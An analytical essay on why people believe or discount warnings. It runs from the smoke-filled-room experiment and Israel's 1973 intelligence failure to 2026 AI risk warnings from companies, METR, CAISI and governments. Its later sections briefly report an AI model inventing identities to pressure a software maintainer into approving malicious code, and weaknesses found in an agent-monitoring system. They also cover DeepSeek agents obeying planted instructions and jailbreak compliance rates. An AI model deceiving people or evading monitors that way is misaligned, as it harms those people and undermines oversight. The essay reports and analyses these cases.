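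Campbell says that, logically, a proposed solution should not influence anyone's belief in the problem. That is slightly too strong, because a reader can learn something about the sender from the solution. A Republican who sees a climate forecast paired with a proposed carbon tax may suspect that the forecaster wanted the tax anyway. Discounting the forecast for that reason would be ordinary motive discounting, and it could be reasonable.

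People who warn of AI catastrophe usually also call for regulation or a slowdown, so they should expect some disbelief from anyone who dislikes those remedies. An experiment could measure this effect by giving everyone the same warning except for the last paragraph, which would call for a pause in some copies and for more spending on defence in others.

### The smoke-filled room

Believing a warning can also be embarrassing. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

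At least one student reported the smoke in 38 percent of the three-person groups. If the students had each behaved as they would have alone, the figure would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent.

Students who stayed may have suspected a fire but feared looking silly, or they may have taken the others' calm as evidence that there was no fire. Only in the second case did they discount the smoke. Those who stayed tended to tell the experimenters afterwards that they had thought it was steam or something else harmless. This favours the second explanation, though people who had just sat coughing in a smoky room had a reason to say so even if it wasn't true. It is sensible to treat other people's calm as evidence if they have judged the smoke for themselves, but in these groups the students were all looking at one another.

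Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, based an argument about AI on this experiment and prefers the first explanation. He points out that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people who sit through smoke will walk out when an alarm rings. He thinks the alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

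Yudkowsky predicted that every sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI) short of a running system would be open to dispute, because when a machine does something impressive, people can always conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. Experts might not see AGI coming either. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised the first one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered an answer. He concluded that people who wait for a clear sign before acting will act too late.

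Grace (2021) replied that fire alarms don't work like this even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people sitting with actors stayed even though an alarm was also ringing. She expects concern to build gradually as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to follow. Social pressure would slow this process but not stop it. A commenter on the forum version of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, objected that there is little evidence of people coordinating well before a disaster, and gave the response to COVID-19 as a counterexample.

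### Looking for a fire alarm in 2026

Yudkowsky was right that no single event would settle the argument. He imagined sceptics near the end pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and people still disagree about how close the danger is. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking, some people in the industry thought the decision was marketing.

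Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong about the embarrassment. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown on 12 September 2026, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him. Few people need to fear looking foolish for a worry that the heads of the leading companies have expressed publicly. Nobody had built AGI as Yudkowsky meant it, and there was no agreed alarm, so the change was much closer to what Grace had described.

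His essay allows that the signs might become blatant "very soon before the end", so he could say that 2026 fits his account too, which makes the prediction hard to refute before the event it concerns. But if fear of looking foolish had been the main obstacle, removing much of it should have led to more action than it did. Several governments refused a slowdown within days, and they gave other reasons.

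### Israel in 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israel had a small standing army and relied on calling up reserves, for which commanders expected at least 48 hours' warning. They began the main call-up about four or five hours before the attack. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

Israeli military intelligence had a theory, later known as "the concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft that could strike Israeli airfields, or missiles that could deter Israel from bombing Egyptian cities. It also held that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The theory rested on good evidence, much of it from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late President Nasser who worked for his successor, Anwar Sadat, and spied for Israel. Marwan had supplied documents that showed Egypt asking the Soviet Union for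 such weapons. The theory had been correct, but it went out of date in October 1972, when Sadat told his generals to prepare a limited war with the weapons they had.

In the spring of 1973, Marwan and other sources warned of an attack in May. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war very unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, disagreed and put the army on a higher state of readiness, known as Blue-White, which lasted until August. He formed new units ahead of schedule and moved equipment closer to the fronts, at a cost of many millions of dollars. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation rose. Historians still disagree about whether Sadat had been bluffing or had postponed a real attack, perhaps because Syria wasn't ready.

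On 25 September 1973, King Hussein of Jordan, whose country was formally at war with Israel, secretly met Prime Minister Golda Meir near Tel Aviv. He told her that Syrian forces were in position to attack and that he thought Syria would act together with Egypt. Israeli military intelligence found little new in his warning. The army still sent more tanks to the Golan Heights, where it faced Syrian forces, and had more than doubled the number there by the time the war began.

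Egypt then massed its army along the Suez Canal for what it called an exercise. It had held exercises before, and according to its chief of staff, it had called up reserves about twenty times that year. On the night of 4 October, the Soviet Union began to fly its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Elazar put the standing army on its highest alert but did not ask for a general call-up. Zeira still considered war improbable. Elazar was also reassured because he had heard nothing from some secret listening devices in Egypt, which he believed were switched on but which Zeira had not activated.

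Late on 5 October Marwan met the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London and told him the war would start the next day at sunset. The message reached Israel before dawn. Elazar asked for a full call-up and an air strike on Syria. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, wanted to call up far fewer men and opposed the strike. Meir approved a large call-up in the morning and rejected the strike because she feared the United States would blame Israel for the war and withhold help. The attack came at about two in the afternoon, several hours before sunset.

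### Theory, false alarm and cost

Zeira discounted the warnings mainly because of his theory. He expected to see Egyptian exercises whether or not war was coming, so he treated each new battalion at the canal as almost no evidence of war. He also gave little weight to Hussein's warning about Syria because he was sure Syria would wait for Egypt. The commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, blamed the theory and recommended removing both Zeira and Elazar from their posts.

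May 1973 is a favourite example of the cry-wolf effect. Sadat wrote in his memoirs that Dayan, when asked why he had not mobilized in October, said Sadat had already made him do it twice, at ten million dollars a time. Sadat had every reason to enjoy that story. The sequence of events supports a narrower version of it. Marwan had been wrong about May, yet his warning in October got most of the reserves moving within hours, so the false alarm had not ruined his credibility. What it had changed was the standing of the two officers who had argued about it. Elazar had overruled Zeira in May and seemed to have been mistaken, and in October he was slower to overrule him again. (Zeira later argued that Marwan was a double agent who had misled Israel. The Mossad rejects this, and Zeira would look less culpable if it were true.)

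The consequences of acting on the warning mattered most on the last morning, when Israel's leaders accepted that war was coming but still spent hours arguing about how many men to call up. Dayan worried about how a full mobilization would look abroad. Meir decided against the air strike although she believed the warning, and that may well have been the right decision, because American supplies proved important later in the war. For the preceding days, it is harder to tell how much the leaders were swayed by the consequences of acting and how much by doubt that war was coming. A call-up would have emptied workplaces and synagogues a few weeks before an election in which the government was campaigning on its security record, and it might have frightened Egypt into attacking. These were reasons to want Zeira's estimate to be right, but no document can show how far they made it more persuasive.

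Israel stood to lose so much from a surprise attack that even an official who believed Zeira could have asked for more precautions. But if Egypt held exercises that looked like preparations for war twenty times a year, calling up the reserves each time would have cost Israel 200 million dollars a year, based on Sadat's figure for a single call-up, and Egypt could have continued the exercises for as long as it liked.

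### Official dissenters

After the war, military intelligence set up a small department to argue against the prevailing view. Its nickname is *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for "the opposite is more likely". Its staff can write to senior commanders directly, which bypasses the filtering described in the last section.

The department's hardest public test came fifty years later. Israeli media have reported that its head warned in writing several times in September 2023 that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, contrary to the general view that Hamas was deterred. If the reports are right, the department did its job, and senior officers discounted its warnings. There is no well-known case of the department correcting a mistaken estimate in time to prevent a surprise, though it may have had successes that remain secret.

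Betts had warned in 1978 that leaders might come to indulge an official dissenter and disregard him. An officer whose job is to disagree will do so whether or not the consensus is wrong, so his objection alone is no evidence that it is wrong. Only the content of his argument can give a commander reason to reconsider, and a busy commander may not read it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found in 2001 that groups thought of more original solutions when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. This supports protecting sincere dissenters, such as the Unit 8200 analyst who took the Hamas exercise seriously, more than it supports appointing official ones.

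### The US administration, from Paris to Mythos

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. David Sacks later said much the same of Anthropic. President Trump had already revoked Joe Biden's order requiring companies to test powerful models and share the results with the government. In June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI testing institute.

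In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, officials began to discuss a formal government review of new models before release. They opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, which the renamed institute was to review. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos. The writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the timing supports his explanation.

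The new policy was erratic. Trump postponed an order to create a voluntary reporting system because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. A few weeks later he issued a shorter order that ruled out compulsory licences. The administration then placed two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, and Anthropic had to cut off existing customers of one of its most advanced models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that critics said this amounted to licensing.

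Officials who thought the danger was imaginary would hardly have gone that far. But the Pentagon was also in a contract dispute with Anthropic, and some officials may have welcomed a way to put pressure on the company.

Mythos differed from earlier warnings in two ways. Officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's word, because the National Security Agency had used the model itself to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. The remedy was also easier for them to accept, because keeping a dangerous American tool out of foreign hands is a familiar task for a security agency and does not require the administration to give up any of its principles. Since the better evidence and the more agreeable remedy arrived together, the episode cannot show which of them changed more minds.

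### Refusing a slowdown

Amodei's call in September 2026 proposed a remedy that Trump disliked. Speaking in Ireland the next day, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising concerns about "things that won't happen". He also said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

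Trump called the push for an AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China, Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China, and European governments also ruled out halting AI (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). A slowdown cannot put each country ahead of the other, so at least one of the two accusations must be wrong. The accusations resemble how pedestrians reacted to an arms plan, which they liked less when they thought it came from Gorbachev.

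The best case for Trump's position doesn't depend on doubting the danger. Suppose a president accepts that racing carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that the risk would fall to 3 percent if both countries slowed down. If China cheated and built the same systems anyway, the risk would stay at 10 percent, and the United States would lose a race it would otherwise have won. He counts losing the race as a loss of 20. The table gives his expected losses for two views of how bad a catastrophe would be.

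| Loss from a catastrophe | Both race | Both slow down | US slows, China cheats | Confidence in China needed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 120 | 22% |

If he thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as losing the race, he should refuse unless he is at least 74 percent sure that China would keep its word. That much confidence would have been hard to justify after Beijing's reply, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether a laboratory is secretly training a model. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be fifty times as bad needs to be only 22 percent sure, even though the two agree on how likely a catastrophe is. If the catastrophe is human extinction, though, the five-times estimate is difficult to defend, because Americans would lose their lives as well as everything a Chinese victory could take from them.

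Other arguments support the president's side. The companies asking for a slowdown are ahead, so a freeze could protect their lead. Delay would also postpone whatever good the technology can do. The administration could point to the export controls as proof that it acts when someone shows it a concrete danger.

This argument justifies rejecting a slowdown that China might not observe, but not rejecting safety tests that would only slightly reduce the United States' lead. A president who relied on it would want to know whether Beijing would accept inspections, because the decision about a slowdown depends on that. The argument also doesn't fit Trump's phrase "things that won't happen", which expresses disbelief. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the concerns as overblown or self-serving.

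However, his words are weak evidence of his beliefs, as Zelensky's were before the Russian invasion. He was due to meet President Xi Jinping on 24 September, and a negotiator who admits that he badly wants both sides to slow down will have to concede more to get it. Together, the administration's words and actions suggest that it believed the warnings about hacking, which its own agencies could check, but doubted the warnings about losing control of AI, which they could not. Competition with China gave it a respectable reason not to examine those doubts. Many voters would give that competition less weight. In the September poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control, slightly fewer than half thought it highly important to compete with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

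### What large companies acknowledge

Companies receive warnings about AI too, and most say little in public about the risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies (the 100 largest and a random 100 from the next 900) for any acknowledgement of 24 risks from AI. They found that 32 percent of the 100 largest acknowledged none of the risks, and they estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none.

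They then compared the results with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk and found no sign that companies paid more attention to the risks the experts considered most severe. The correlation was −0.16, with a range from −0.54 to 0.28, which is wide because they compared so few risks. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the danger of a race in which developers neglect safety, and only four acknowledged that AI might acquire dangerous capabilities. Of the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 mentioned discrimination and two mentioned misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals.

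Weapons and cyberattacks were an exception among the severe risks, ranking second on the companies' list at 35 percent. A cyberattack can hit the company itself, whereas the public would bear most of the harm from a reckless race. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies free to choose what they report will include threats to their own finances and neglect harm to others. Companies in more exposed industries did acknowledge more, by about 7 percentage points for each step on a five-point vulnerability scale. Even so, companies that the experts rated extremely vulnerable to a risk failed to mention it 77 percent of the time.

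A company may leave a risk out of its annual report even if its directors believe in it. A director may privately worry about misalignment but see no advantage in being the first in the industry to mention it. A developer that acknowledged the danger of racing would also be criticising its own business plan, and could expect people to ask why it was still racing. The experts may lean towards concern, since people who think AI is harmless seldom become experts on its risks. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed and have said far more about catastrophe than most companies.

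Saeri and colleagues collected the documents in January and February 2026, before Mythos and that summer's security incidents. Collecting a second set would show whether the companies responded as the White House did, by taking hacking more seriously but not the other items on the list.

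## Warnings from evaluators and governments

Companies that choose which AI risks to report tend to leave out risks to other people. Outside evaluators and governments don't sell AI, so they have less reason to omit those risks, and their warnings are harder to dismiss as advertising. But evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them, and a government may want to discredit a rival.

### What evaluators depend on

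METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It runs mainly on donations and accepts none from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones. It does accept significant free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The free access is worth millions of dollars, and Anthropic can end it at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. An accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Part of the case is conjecture, though. Gyges suspects that ten million dollars from a grant-maker backed by Anthropic investors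 reached METR through a tacit understanding, but admits that this can't be proved.

These ties could distort METR's work in either direction. Friendship and the fear of losing access would make it soften bad news. But people who join an organisation that studies loss of control probably worry about it already, which is a knowledge bias towards alarm. A reader who thinks METR has exaggerated a danger can attribute the exaggeration to this shared worry, but not to the fear of upsetting Anthropic.

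Like the dam's owner, an evaluator that holds back warnings for fear of losing access warns less often, but its warnings are no weaker as evidence. Its silence, however, is much weaker evidence of safety. Say an evaluator would warn with probability 0.8 about a dangerous model and 0.1 about a safe one if it held nothing back. Its silence would then divide the odds of danger by 4.5, but by only about 1.6 if it suppressed half its warnings. Readers who share Gyges's suspicion should therefore discount METR's reassurances much more than its warnings.

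In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one of its criteria, meaning that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The last condition is hard for an evaluator to meet if it can't do this work without the company's data.

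### Twice as fast

METR had by then spent two months separately investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

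In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the team was not unanimous.

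The part of the evidence that METR could publish comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

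METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If the pace doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but much less sure of the 80 percent figure. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

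### What Anthropic said in August

Three months earlier, Anthropic had said in its public August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR saw a private version in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

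The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader who had only the public version might easily have pictured 1.3 or 1.5. This is organizational filtering at the last step, between what a company writes for itself and what it publishes. Two was also the most important figure, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

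METR (2026) had earlier found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted how much the February report relied on evidence the public could not see. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access, which counts against the idea that critics lose access. METR still warns that it could lose access to companies in future if it objects to redactions.

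### What an outside reader can check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow the work down, and forecasts.

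Readers can best check the conclusions about models that anyone can use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's tests of public models, with their methods and robustness checks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, two weeks after the main report. But public models may not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at those models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation, but no outsider can rerun the tests that produced them.

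METR did not rerun them either. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so its independent analysis relied on Anthropic's records of its own measurements. If Anthropic had recorded its scores wrongly, METR might have noticed an inconsistency in the interviews, but it might not have. Readers also have to trust METR about why AI deserves most of the credit, because the reasons are redacted. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had planned to check, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR reached any conclusion.

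Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much can depend on the published figure. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. Suppose each used to supply half of it, and computing power is growing no faster than before. For total progress to double, methods must then improve three times as fast. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better methods. On that assumption the threefold figure has to be squared, so AI would have to speed up the researchers ninefold. If total progress had sped up only 1.3 times, the same steps would give about 2.6, and if it had tripled, they would give 25. Anyone can follow the steps, but they greatly magnify METR's uncertainty about the starting figure.

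Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern for a company that considers the AI race dangerous. But a company that cared only about its trade secrets would give the same reason, so readers can learn little from it about Anthropic's motives.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's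 reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is stronger. The fear of helping rivals explains why Anthropic won't publish the evidence, but a rival would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless somebody leaked it. White's agreement with METR also adds little, because Anthropic supplied the data.

### An American test of Chinese models

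Governments have technical bodies that test AI models and security agencies that gather intelligence, and the two produce very different evidence. In the autumn of 2025, one technical body, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation in which it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones.

CAISI reported that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. When CAISI used a common *jailbreak*, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

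CAISI clearly has a stake in what its evaluations find. It is part of the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business, and the White House had told it to examine Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results of its DeepSeek evaluation as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, which he would be very unlikely to have done if DeepSeek had outperformed the American models.

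But DeepSeek lets anyone download these models. A ministry in Kenya or Brazil could run one on its own computers, try the jailbreak and count the refusals. Because outsiders can check CAISI's claim, it is in that respect easier to trust than METR's, although CAISI has the worse motive. A government that dismissed the 94 percent figure because Washington published it, without running the test, would be making the same mistake as the SEC staff who never telephoned the record-keepers to check.

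The evaluation does not fully support Lutnick's remarks. CAISI chose the models and the tests. Anyone who has downloaded a model can strip out its safeguards, so a high refusal rate would have done little to stop a determined criminal. Even if American models resist hijacking better, the break-ins of 2026 showed that they have other dangers. The results are also a year old, and a neutral government should test the model it means to use.

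### The copying accusation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The method, called *distillation*, is to train a model on the answers of a stronger one. It is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

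*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. Defending the technique is not an admission that any particular company broke the rules. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it did not deliberately train an earlier model on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it used contained some of them.

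A neutral government can accept part of the accusation without trusting either side. Nobody seriously disputes that Chinese developers use distillation, and the American companies have account records that bear on who distilled their models. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. But if the agencies relied on such records, they are largely repeating a warning from Anthropic and OpenAI, which lose customers to the firms they accuse.

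The importance of the copying is less certain. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts are convenient, since the US government wants tighter controls and Chinese companies want credit for their own work. A third country deciding whether to buy a Chinese model can mostly ignore this disagreement, because a model can be safe or dangerous whether or not it was copied.

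### A warning with many authors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an attempt to produce a warning that doesn't come from any single country or company. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, isn't neutral, since he is one of the best-known people warning about AI, but the report records where experts disagree. For example, some find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention.

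The report summarises published research and recommends no policies. This makes it easier for governments with different interests to support it, but also limits what they can learn from it. A panel that relies on public evidence could not have used what METR saw at Anthropic. Agreeing on a text also takes time. The report appeared on 3 February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Because full editions are slow to produce, the panel has begun to publish shorter updates between them.

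The United States had backed the first edition in January 2025 but declined to back this one. That is very weak evidence of a fault in the report. The administration that declined had also refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, and it rejected global governance of AI at the Delhi summit a year later, so it would probably have withheld its support whatever the experts had written. The other governments' support is almost as hard to interpret, because it committed them to nothing. When European governments that backed the report ruled out halting AI that September, they did not contradict it.

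### Comparing the senders

| Sender | Motive to mislead | Track record | Independence | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Sales, recruits, influence over rules | Largely right about hacking; main forecasts still open | Make and hold the measurements | Choose what to publish |
| Evaluators such as METR | Keeping access; staff who already worry about AI | Short | No company money, but company data and free use of models | Company can redact |
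| Technical government bodies | National industry and the policy of the day | Short; tests of public models are repeatable | Can run their own tests | Politicians influence what they test and how they announce it |
| Security agencies | Advantage over a rival country | Right about Ukraine in 2022, wrong about Iraq in 2003 | May repeat what companies tell them | Cannot reveal sources |
| International expert panel | Small, though worried experts may be keener to join | Few dated claims to score | Many countries, but one shared body of research | Slow drafting; public evidence only |

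No sender is strong in every column. The international panel has the weakest motive to mislead but the least access to new evidence, while the companies have the strongest motive and the most access. Recipients gain most by combining warnings from senders with different weaknesses. For example, a claim deserves more belief if METR supports it from inside a company and CAISI confirms it on a released model than if two evaluators draw it from the same redacted file.

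### Joint tests, shared incidents and published methods

Rival testers could examine the same model together. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested a model from Meta and found that small differences in method could change the results. That finding helps testers, but there is no sign that the exercise changed any government's policy, and all three were already on friendly terms. A joint test by American and Chinese institutes would be more persuasive, because each side would want to catch the other cheating.

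METR also ran a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside AI companies, in which four competitors took part: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions. Access therefore doesn't always require heavy redaction, although secrets about how to speed up research are more valuable to a competitor than most of what the pilot covered.

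Shared incident reports have the advantage that two parties with different interests describe the same event. Bot Mutiny summarises one from 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. Anthropic described the behaviour, and the institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. The event embarrassed both, so neither is likely to have invented it. In another case, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. OpenAI apparently acted on the warning. It said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the working system, but METR has not verified the repairs.

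Critics can attack a warning on its merits when its methods are published. METR is best known for a graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time people need for the task. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. Nobody can write a comparable critique of the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Transformer also complains that flawed research can win over even experts if it looks rigorous, so publishing a method does not ensure that people read it critically.

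METR's November report did change some minds. Cotra called it the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, and the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts within a week. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly and wondered why anyone was surprised. Anthropic's staff had been giving warnings for months, and six weeks earlier the company had published an estimate that AI was speeding up its work by a factor of at least 1.5. Yet Ryan Greenblatt, who works at METR, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

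This looks like motive discounting that lifted once a sender with less at stake made the claim. METR's figure was also higher and came with more analysis, so the change of sender can't explain the whole effect. The people known to have changed their forecasts also already took the danger seriously. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that President Trump's administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, and there is no sign that the report changed that.

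Anthropic may be the most important recipient of such warnings. In the week METR published its report, Anthropic still warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The day after the report, Cotra argued that the company had already met it. Anthropic accepted this in its amended filing of 10 November, but based its conclusion on its own expectations rather than METR's estimate.
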